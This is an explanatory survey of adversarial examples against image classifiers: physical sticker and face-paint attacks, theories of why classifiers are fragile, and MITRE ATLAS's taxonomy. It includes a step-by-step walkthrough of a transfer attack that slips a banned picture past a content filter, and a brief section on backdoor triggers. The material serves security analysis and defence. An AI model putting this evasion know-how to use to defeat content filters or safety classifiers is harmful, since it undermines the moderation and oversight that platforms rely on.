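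*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using altered speed-limit signs against a car's sign reader. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the broadest test of such systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 car models from popular brands and tried to keep them from displaying stop signs or 25 mph signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimized stickers against two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars.

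The researchers chose three attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: Eykholt's method (RP2), one from 2019 (SIB) and one from 2022 (FTE). Two of the cars could recognize stop signs and three could recognize speed limit signs, which made five pairs of car and sign. With two proxy models, this meant ten tests for each attack. They ran every test three times, and the three runs always gave the same result.

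| Attack | Transfer to research models, as published | Successful tests on cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader, and the attack with the highest published success rate never worked. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because none had public code. Their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the original research models, so poor copies are unlikely to explain the failures on the cars.

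One reason for the gap may be memory. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it, three of the four cars still remembered it a minute later and forgot it only after driving past the place. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register it. If it succeeds with probability fᵢ at moment i, then over m moments

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

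chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has a 50% chance of working at each of five moments, hiding a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and making a false sign appear succeeds 96.9% of the time. Research papers usually report the average of the fᵢ, which is 50% in both cases. Wang and colleagues recalculated the white-box results by combining the moments instead of averaging them. The success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. The version of SIB that makes false signs appear reached 87.6%, so this neglected kind of attack may be the more dangerous one. The team did not test that version on the cars.

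Memory can't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The test speed also favoured the cars. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, where a sign readable from 30 metres stays in view for about 13 seconds. At 25 miles per hour it would be in view for less than three seconds, so by the same formula the attack would have to survive fewer moments. The 6.67% figure is therefore good evidence that success on research models doesn't carry over to cars in general, but a poor estimate of the risk on the road.

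### Painted faces

Face recognition now uses newer networks than those Sharif's group attacked. Some are transformers, which relate all parts of a picture to one another. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested face paint against seven convolutional networks and three transformers in *Adversarial Camouflage*. Unlike the spectacles, their pattern isn't made for one wearer. The search for a pattern adjusts only the colours, width and angle of stripes or chevrons, so that people can paint the result by hand.

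In simulation, the best chevrons for one FaceNet network cut its accuracy to 0.6%. They also cut the accuracy of TransFace, a transformer, to 36.4% and that of another convolutional network to 57.9%. When the search was limited to a fixed list of colours, accuracy was 3.7%, 70.8% and 83.1% respectively. The optimised patterns worked significantly better than random ones, so paint alone doesn't account for the effect.

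After running simulations, Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested three painted patterns on 20 people and took 1,120 photographs. They report that the simulations had overestimated the effect on real faces, though the simulated rankings of the patterns and networks were mostly correct. The paint was very effective against convolutional networks and gave mixed results against transformers. It is not designed to be inconspicuous, since its purpose is to protect privacy in public. MITRE has run its own exercise against a face-identification system, and ATLAS has an entry for physical countermeasures of this kind.

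### What a physical test has to report

A 100% success rate is weaker evidence when it comes from few trials. If an attack works in three runs out of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence limit, even if the runs are independent. For 15 out of 15, the limit is 18%. By the same arithmetic, each combination that failed three times on Wang's cars could have a success rate as high as 63%, so the evidence against the attacks comes from the 28 such failures taken together. Runs on one sunny afternoon in one place also provide little evidence about how the attacks would perform in rain or at dusk.

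A report should break the results down by distance and angle. The graffiti stickers had a success rate of 66.7%, but all five failures came at 10 feet or less and none at 15 feet or more. The stickers would endanger a car that acts on its early readings, but a system that displays the sign until the car passes it might need only one correct reading near the sign.

The test also has to run the whole recognition system. Eykholt's group cropped every picture of the road sign by hand before classifying it. With random crops that still contained most of the sign, the black and white stickers produced the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, down from 100% and 80%. A car must detect the sign before it can classify it. Lu and others showed in 2017 that these stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, and Eykholt's group responded with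 a version of the attack designed for a detector.

A test of a physical attack needs photographs of the unaltered object from the same positions, to show how often the system fails without an attack. If the attack adds something to the object, a second control should add the same kind of thing without the computed pattern, such as plain spectacles, random face paint or ordinary graffiti.

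## Why small perturbations change the classifier's answer

Faint patterns and garish stickers can both fool a classifier because it responds strongly to changes that people ignore or discount. Researchers disagree about what causes this sensitivity. In 2013, Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial images form extremely rare pockets scattered throughout the space of pictures, much as the rational numbers are among the reals. The group also suggested that the strong nonlinearity of deep networks makes these pockets possible. Later explanations have mostly moved away from this idea.

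### Linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, so many tiny changes add up to a large shift, as in the earlier filter example. Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but designers build them largely from parts that behave linearly because this makes them easier to train. A perturbation that works on a linear model should therefore also work on a deep network.

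If classifiers respond almost linearly to their inputs, the direction of a perturbation should matter more than the exact point it reaches, and wrong labels should fill broad regions instead of pockets. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on an image of a digit, changed by steadily increasing amounts (ε) in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method. The network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong label stayed the same over a wide range of ε.

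The argument also predicts that adversarial examples made for one network will fool others, assuming that networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. To test this, Goodfellow's group made adversarial digits using a deep network and ran them through a linear classifier and an RBF network, a nonlinear type whose units respond only near particular points. When the linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the deep network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference supports the prediction. But random choices among nine wrong labels would match only about 11% of the time, so the RBF network also shared many of the deep network's errors. The researchers attribute some of these shared errors to a linear component in the RBF network's behaviour and accept that linearity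 doesn't explain all of them.

The RBF network misread 55.4% of digits altered with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network. However, it generalises poorly to new pictures. The group also tested whether adversarial examples exploit quirks that would average out across several networks. A combination of twelve networks still misread 91.1% of the digits designed to fool it.

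Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's relative effect need not increase. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and at 200 × 200. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels. This objection depends on the extra pixels repeating the old pattern, as they do in an enlarged image. If the extra pixels varied independently and the weights had mixed signs, their contributions to the score would partly cancel while the attacker's changes would still add up.

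Their other counterexample, which is harder to answer, uses two classes of 100 × 100 pictures. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach its boundary, and people would also see that picture as halfway between the classes. Like the filter in the earlier worked example, this classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it has no adversarial examples. Linearity therefore makes small changes add up only if the weights point in a direction that people don't notice.

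### Tilted boundaries and overfitting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real pictures vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose that the average pictures of two classes lie at a distance a on either side of a boundary, and that no picture in the data varies in some other direction z. Tilting the boundary towards z by an angle θ changes none of the labels, but the distance from each average picture to the boundary becomes

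a · cos θ

At 89°, the boundary is 57 times closer than before. Tilting still has little effect on accuracy if the data vary slightly along z. In one of their calculations, the variance along z is a millionth of the variance in the other direction. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels but, by the formula above, brings the boundary more than six times closer.

Overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the training set, can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of their half-black and half-white pictures with pure noise. With regularisation, which here limits how far training can go to fit awkward examples, the boundary tilted by only 3°. Without it, the classifier fitted every noise picture, the boundary tilted by 87°, and faint, noise-like perturbations changed the label.

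Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason. But overfitting alone doesn't easily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. As Goodfellow's group had already pointed out, networks that fit different accidental patterns should make different mistakes. Regularisation is also a fragile remedy. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digit data before training, it no longer prevented the tilt. One resulting classifier had an ordinary error rate of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length about 10⁻¹⁸ changed its answer. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep adversarial examples closer to realistic pictures.

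### Useful features that people do not see

Tilting the boundary can also improve accuracy. Suppose two classes differ in two independent measurements. The first averages 1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative. A classifier that uses only the first is right 84% of the time, and its boundary is at a distance of 1 from each class average. The best classifier uses both and is right 92% of the time, but it gives the second measurement ten times as much weight, and its boundary is only 0.2 from each class average. Collecting more data would not remove this weakness, because using the second measurement improves accuracy.

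Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image datasets contain many patterns like the second measurement. They define a feature as a function q that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · q(x)] > 0

and robustly useful if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst allowed perturbation:

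E[min y · q(x + δ)] > 0, with the minimum taken over all allowed δ

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Ordinary training reinforces anything that predicts the label, so a network will use non-robust features whenever they help, and an attacker can exploit them to change its answer.

To test the idea, the researchers built a training set that looks mislabelled:

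1. Take a training picture, such as a cat, and choose another class t, such as "dog".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary classifier label the picture "dog".
3. Store the picture, which still looks like a cat, with the label "dog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures, then test it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

In one version, each picture got a randomly chosen label t. In the other, every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible animal would learn, for example, to label cats as dogs and would fail the test.

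| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be correct 10% of the time. The network trained on fixed wrong labels must have learned something from the perturbations that also identifies real dogs, so at least some perturbations contain useful patterns.

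The group also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. They adjusted unrelated pictures until an adversarially trained network represented each one in almost the same way as a chosen training picture. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a classifier with some resistance to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the adjustments, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance.

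Non-robust features could also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data would learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with fixed wrong labels. The architectures that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper. According to the overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), two initially sceptical commenters independently reproduced the relabelling experiment. The disagreement is mainly about what the result means.

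Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether the perturbations contain faint traces of ordinary, robust features by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Trained with random wrong labels, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures, so leakage explains part of the earlier random-label result. Trained with fixed wrong labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed-label result in the earlier table, 43.7%, is therefore the better evidence, although it is the lower figure.

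In another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a flaw in the definition. A robust, useful feature mixed with a fragile one that predicts nothing still counts as useful and non-robust. The original authors accept this but reply that reversing only the useless part could not have taught a network to recognise real pictures, so such mixtures don't explain the experiment.

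Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features. His attack lowers the loss for the wrong label t on one network while keeping the loss for the correct label y low on ten others:

minimise J(x′, t) on the target network + average of J(x′, y) on the other ten

He then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with fixed wrong labels.

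| Attack | Budget | Fools its target | Fools a newly trained network | Real accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞, 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | L∞, 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD | L2, 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's | L2, 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

His examples exploit flaws of a single network. They fool that network almost every time but rarely fool others, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about real pictures. He also showed that overfitting can cause vulnerability when the data contain no fragile features. For this he used pictures that were each entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from about −1 to 1, so a classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9. A network trained until it fitted nearly every wrong label gave a different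 answer after a change of 0.01, whereas stopping the training early produced a robust network.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that fixing bugs will not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit patterns that help classify real pictures. Nakkiran's results are compatible with this and strengthen the link between useful features and transfer.

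Wallace, another commenter, showed that networks can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels, including a model's ordinary mistakes and its answers on an unrelated dataset. One interpretation is that the new network partly copies how the old one classifies. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying helps on real pictures only if the copied features are useful there. Their reply is fair, but Wallace's result makes the original experiment less surprising, because adversarial perturbations are only one of several ways to pass such features from one network to another.

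Nobody has a complete description of these features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of usefulness: whether a network can learn good general representations from non-robust features alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues for separating examples that use such features from "adversarial bugs" like Nakkiran's.

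### Distances in many dimensions

Another explanation does not depend on the kind of network. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues used artificial data made up of points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to identify which sphere a point lies on, and perfect accuracy is possible.

Suppose that it mislabels a small share of the inner sphere. To keep the errors as far as possible from the other points, they should all lie together in one round cap. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) applies this fact, the isoperimetric inequality for spheres, to the same data. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, at least half of all points then lie within about

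z / √n

of an error, where z is the number of standard deviations that cuts off the same share of a normal distribution. For an error rate of one in a million, z is about 4.75. In 500 dimensions, half of the points are then within 0.21 of an error, although the other sphere is 0.3 away. In 50,000 dimensions the distance is 0.02. The errors can be too rare for ordinary testing to find, and *Distance Learner* (2022) did find adversarial examples on these spheres without observing any ordinary errors.

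The result depends on the data being spread evenly over the sphere and on the error rate being above zero. Real photographs are not spread evenly, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says they may lie near a structured surface of far fewer dimensions. It concludes that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Failure is not inevitable on the spheres either. Two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses such distances to argue that a modest amount of data is enough for a nearly perfect, robust classifier, although standard networks have great difficulty finding one.

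### Too little data

Schmidt and colleagues studied how many training pictures a robust classifier needs. A simple example shows why it might need more than an ordinary one. Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is shifted by 0.05 in one direction for one class and in the opposite direction for the other, and has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner must learn the direction for each pixel and then add up the evidence from all the pixels. To classify about 98% of pictures correctly, it needs the right direction for 70% of the pixels, which takes about 110 training pictures. If an attacker can shift every pixel by 0.025, the learner needs the right direction for 95% of them to reach the same accuracy, which takes about 1,080 pictures.

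In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt's group trained networks against an L∞ attack on training sets of different sizes. They tried several network sizes and training budgets on each set and kept the best result, so that one poor choice of network would not determine the outcome. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching the same accuracy without an attack.

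The extra pictures may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into a part for wrong answers and a part for answers that change when the picture is perturbed. Measuring the second part requires no labels, and adding unlabelled pictures improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two simple kinds of artificial data that more data can make robust models lag further behind standard ones.

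A shortage of data explains why a robust classifier is hard to learn, but not why ordinary training produces such a fragile one, so this explanation is most useful when combined with one of the others.

### Comparison with human vision

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon, because people decide which changes should not matter. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed et al., 2018) reports that adversarial perturbations also influenced people's answers when they saw the images for a fraction of a second. This suggests that people and networks share some sensitivities at first glance, though people normally classify adversarial images correctly when they have time to look properly.

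If non-robust features were the only important difference between networks and people, a network trained to ignore them should categorise pictures much as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two convolutional networks and two transformers, all ImageNet classifiers trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255.

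The researchers used an image generator to search for pictures on which two of the classifiers strongly disagreed, with one labelling a picture "lion", for example, and the other "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures, covering all six pairs of classifiers and eight classes. Sixty people each judged 168 of them, choosing between the two labels and saying how certain they were, so each picture got ten judgments.

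| Comparison | Agreement with individual people |
|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other people who saw the same picture | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on pictures made to target other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Individual people with one another, on all pictures | 81.3% on average |

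The average over the four classifiers in the first row had to be 50%, because the two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers and so exactly one of them agreed with each person. A single classifier could still have done much better than the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated a case in which one classifier matched human judgment and found that its agreement would have been about 86–88%. None of the four real classifiers came close to that, even on pictures that all ten people labelled the same way.

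The 17 other classifiers provide better evidence of a general difference, because the researchers didn't use them to make or select the pictures. All of them did better than chance, but on average they agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

The pictures are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since they were not made by altering an original image within a perturbation budget. Adversarial training keeps a classifier's answers stable only within a small distance of real photographs, and these pictures can lie well outside that range, so the study doesn't show that the training failed at its task. Reznik and colleagues cite other studies in which images designed to control robust networks also affected human judgments, so robust networks and people seem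 to share some sensitivities. The study covered only classifiers trained for one norm and one budget.

### Which explanations can be true together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they address different parts of the problem. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, but not why the weights favour patterns that people overlook. Useful features and overfitting both explain this preference, and Nakkiran's experiments indicate that networks are vulnerable for both reasons. Tanay and Griffin's framework also allows for both, since a boundary can tilt because the tilt improves accuracy on new pictures or because it fits noise. The original idea of scattered pockets fits the evidence less well, because Goodfellow's group found broad regions of wrong labels.

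Researchers do not yet know how much each cause contributes in ordinary networks. One test would be to train networks on steadily larger sets of correctly labelled photographs and measure the size of the smallest perturbation that fools them. That size should grow considerably if overfitting is the main cause, but stay small if useful features are, because those features keep predicting the label however many photographs there are. Under the sphere argument, the size can grow only slowly as errors become rarer, but applying the argument's formula to photographs would require knowing how they are distributed.

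The relabelling experiment is a more direct test of a particular attack. If a network trained on the perturbed pictures can classify real ones, the perturbations contain useful features. The uploader from the earlier sections needs such perturbations, because a perturbation that exploits a flaw found only in the proxy model will probably fail on the platform's classifier.

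## How ATLAS classifies adversarial examples

ATLAS covers adversarial examples under several entries because it classifies techniques by what attackers do. Making an altered picture, using it, and obtaining a proxy model are separate entries. An uploader who gets one banned picture past a platform's filter may use five or six techniques.

### From a threat matrix to monthly releases

MITRE and Microsoft released the first version of ATLAS in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. In spring 2021 Cardiff University, Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several other organisations joined them for version 2.0, and the group renamed the matrix ATLAS. When the website opened in June 2021, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021).

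By September 2025 the catalogue had more than twice as many techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE introduced the maturity label, which grades the evidence behind each technique, in that month's release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that releases now come out monthly and that users can filter the matrix by maturity. Cunningham and Dotter credit a project that began in 2024 with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

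Little of this growth concerns image classifiers. All 15 techniques and sub-techniques that MITRE added in September 2025 deal with language models, AI agents or the data they draw on. The main entries for adversarial examples in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) date from May 2021, although their text has changed since.

### Making the picture and using it

Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) covers making adversarial examples. MITRE defines adversarial data as inputs "modified such that they cause the adversary's desired effect in the target model". ATLAS lists this technique under AI Attack Staging, the tactic that covers preparing an attack. Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) covers using data that "prevents an AI model from correctly identifying the contents of the data".

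The separation makes sense because an attacker can use the same kind of picture for different purposes. Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) describes feeding a model adversarial inputs over time until its owner loses confidence in it. In Spamming AI System with Chaff Data (AML.T0046), the attacker causes so many detections that staff waste their time checking them. An attacker could do this by altering thousands of harmless pictures so that the platform's filter flags them. This attacker would calculate the perturbations the same way as the uploader, but would not be trying to get a banned picture through.

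Evade AI Model can serve more than one tactic. MITRE links it to Impact in the July 2026 data, and PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the catalogue, also lists Defense Evasion and Initial Access. Attacks described earlier illustrate all three:

| Tactic | Attacker's goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion | Avoid detection by AI-enabled security software | An altered malicious PDF gets past a detector |
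| Initial Access | Get into a system | Patterned spectacles get the wearer past a face-recognition check |
| Impact | Manipulate or disrupt an AI system | Stickers make a car misread a stop sign |

The banned picture is harder to classify. It fits Defense Evasion if a content filter counts as security software. It also fits Impact, because MITRE includes manipulating business processes under that tactic. Two analysts could therefore correctly file the same upload under different tactics.

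In April 2026 MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in ATT&CK into Stealth and Defense Impairment. As of the July 2026 release, ATLAS still has one Defense Evasion tactic, last edited in April 2025, with a link to ATT&CK's TA0005. Going by the new names, the uploader's picture would belong under Stealth, since the filter keeps working normally on everyone else's pictures. A team that uses both catalogues has to work out this mapping itself.

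### Five ways to craft adversarial data

MITRE divides Craft Adversarial Data into five sub-techniques. Four of them differ mainly in what the attacker knows about the target or can do with it.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker has | Example | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000) | The whole target model | Fast gradient sign method, PGD | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.001) | The target's answers to queries | ZOO, Square Attack, HopSkipJump | Demonstrated |
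| Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | One or more proxy models | Papernot's attack on MetaMind | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003) | A guess about what the model relies on | Spammers breaking up suspicious words | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | A model that somebody has already poisoned | A small white square that the model has learned to obey | Demonstrated |

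The first three match the way researchers group attacks. However, Black-Box Optimization covers both attackers who see a score for every class and attackers who see only the top label. Those who see only the label need far more queries, which matters a great deal for detection. ATLAS comes closest to recording this difference in a separate entry, Discover AI Model Outputs (AML.T0063), which covers attackers who find class scores, in logs or in a service's responses, that the system doesn't need to reveal.

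MITRE describes white-box examples as the most effective against their target and black-box attacks as generally less effective. This rule is reasonable but has exceptions, such as the digit classifier on which Square Attack did far better than PGD.

MITRE is more optimistic about Black-Box Transfer than the evidence supports. It expects that an attack on proxy models "will likely then work for the target model" if the proxies are close enough to the target. The stickers that Wang's group tried on commercial cars nearly always failed, although the same attacks had often transferred between research models. An attacker who can't query the target has no good way to check whether a proxy is close enough.

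None of the five sub-techniques specifies a norm or a budget, or separates targeted from untargeted attacks. A barely visible change that produces one chosen label out of a thousand goes under the same heading as an obvious change that produces any wrong label. This is acceptable in an index of attacker behaviour, but a team testing its classifier against White-Box Optimization has to choose the norm, budget and goal itself, and those choices largely decide the result.

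### A transfer attack, entry by entry

If the platform rents its filter from a company that sells the same classifier to anyone, the uploader can open an account and copy the classifier, as Papernot's group did with hosted digit classifiers.

| What the uploader does | ATLAS entry | Tactic | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends pictures to the company's service and records the labels | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | AI Model Access | Realized |
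| Trains a proxy model on the pictures and labels | Train Proxy via Replication (AML.T0005.001) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| Computes a perturbation for the banned picture on the proxy | Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
| Sends the altered picture to the company's service to see whether the label has changed | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | AI Attack Staging | Demonstrated |
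| Uploads the picture to the platform | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Impact or Defense Evasion | Realized |

An inference API lets customers send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. MITRE points out that systems relying on the same hosted model share its weaknesses, so an attacker can look for those weaknesses through the API and then exploit them in any application that uses the model.

The platform itself doesn't offer an API to its filter, so uploaders only see whether their pictures appear. ATLAS has a separate entry for reaching a model indirectly through a product built on it, AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047). If the company did not sell its classifier to the public, this entry would replace the first one in the table, and the uploader would have to collect labels by posting pictures.

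An analyst could add more detail at the start by classifying the opening of the account under Establish Accounts (AML.T0021) and the downloading of attack code under Adversarial AI Attack Implementations (AML.T0016.000). For the second, MITRE names CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which are research libraries that attackers could repurpose.

The company and the platform see different parts of the attack. The company receives the queries used to train the proxy, perhaps several thousand, and later the one that verifies the result. The platform receives a single upload. Neither sees the uploader train the proxy or calculate the perturbation, because both happen on the uploader's own computer. MITRE notes that this makes offline preparation difficult to mitigate, and that verification may escape notice because it takes so few queries.

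An uploader who downloads a public classifier can skip the first step. The second step is then Use Pre-Trained Model (AML.T0005.002), and the company receives no training queries that it could notice. This route is the easiest and the hardest to notice, but MITRE gives it only the lowest maturity label, feasible.

The table lists the entries in the order the uploader uses them, which is not always the order of the columns in the ATLAS matrix. AI Model Access is the fourth of the matrix's 16 columns, AI Attack Staging is the thirteenth and Impact is the last. If the final step counts as Defense Evasion, the attack moves back from the thirteenth column to the eighth, so the columns are a poor guide to how far an attack has progressed.

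Copying the classifier also matches another entry, Extract AI Model (AML.T0024.002). MITRE describes its method in the same words as in Train Proxy via Replication. In both, the attacker repeatedly queries the model, collects its outputs and trains a separate model on them. Only the purpose differs, as extraction is meant to steal intellectual property and falls under the Exfiltration tactic. An investigator who finds thousands of suspicious queries in a log may not be able to tell which entry applies until the attacker uses the copy.

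### Stickers, spectacles and road signs

Craft Adversarial Data has no sub-technique for physical objects. Two other entries cover the physical side of an attack, and ATLAS labels both "demonstrated". Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), which MITRE added in March 2025, covers making or buying items such as stickers and T-shirts with adversarial patterns. It is a sub-technique of Acquire Infrastructure, which also covers rented servers and domain names. Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) covers influencing a model through the physical environment its data comes from.

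Eykholt's altered stop signs would involve four ATLAS techniques. The researchers computed the sticker pattern with White-Box Optimization, and printing the stickers falls under Physical Countermeasures. Putting them on a sign in the street would be Physical Environment Access, and Evade AI Model applies once a classifier misreads the sign.

Physical Countermeasures also includes disguises, decoys, and laser pointers or light bulbs that interfere with a sensor. A laser that dazzles a camera ruins the picture for people as well as for the classifier, so it does not produce an adversarial example in the usual sense. The distinction hardly matters to a security team, because the camera has failed either way, but a count of incidents under this entry could include attacks that used no adversarial pattern.

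MITRE suggests in its description of Verify Attack that an attacker may check an attack digitally and carry it out physically later. A digital check is weak evidence that the physical version will work, since most of the targeted examples in Kurakin's test stopped working after being printed and photographed.

### Deepfakes

The definition of Evade AI Model also covers using the technique Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) to fool a model that expects authentic data. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, gives the same definition on its page *Evade AI Model*. One use MITRE mentions is getting into systems that check faces or other biometric features.

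A deepfake usually works differently from an adversarial example. When Sharif and colleagues wore patterned spectacles, people still recognised them, but the network identified them as somebody else. People and the network both identify a good deepfake of a bank customer as the customer, and the network's error is to accept the picture as genuine. A deepfake need not be an original image with a small perturbation added, so the norms and perturbation budgets used to measure robustness may not apply.

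Grouping the two is convenient for someone responsible for a face-recognition login, because both let the wrong person in. But it makes evasion attacks on classifiers harder to count, since a report filed under Evade AI Model may not involve adversarial examples.

Images that an attacker generates from scratch, as in the Berkeley method that shares the name ATLAS, are also hard to fit under Craft Adversarial Data. They serve the same purpose as other adversarial data, but MITRE's definition requires modified inputs.

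### Inputs that waste energy

MITRE counts "maximizing energy consumption" among the effects of adversarial data. Inputs designed to make a model use as much power or time as possible are called sponge examples. The model may still label them correctly, so they may not meet the strict definition of an adversarial example, which requires a wrong label.

Its use does not fit Evade AI Model either. In March 2026, ATLAS added the sub-technique Resource-Intensive Queries (AML.T0034.001), which mentions sponge examples for vision and language models. It belongs to Cost Harvesting, in which the attacker aims to increase the victim's bills. If the attacker wants to slow or stop the service, Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) fits better. That entry also mentions inputs that demand heavy, useless computation. Both entries fall under the Impact tactic.

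ATLAS rates the maturity of Resource-Intensive Queries as "feasible" and that of Denial of AI Service as "demonstrated". The second rating is not evidence that sponge examples have worked against a realistic system, because Denial of AI Service also includes overloading a service with a flood of ordinary requests.

### Backdoor triggers

In July 2026, ATLAS still listed Insert Backdoor Trigger alongside the optimisation methods as one of the five sub-techniques of Craft Adversarial Data. It differs from the other four because it works only on a model that someone has tampered with. The attacker uses a pattern fixed in advance instead of searching for a perturbation. MITRE's general description of Craft Adversarial Data says that attackers choose a method according to their knowledge and access, but it lists only the other four methods.

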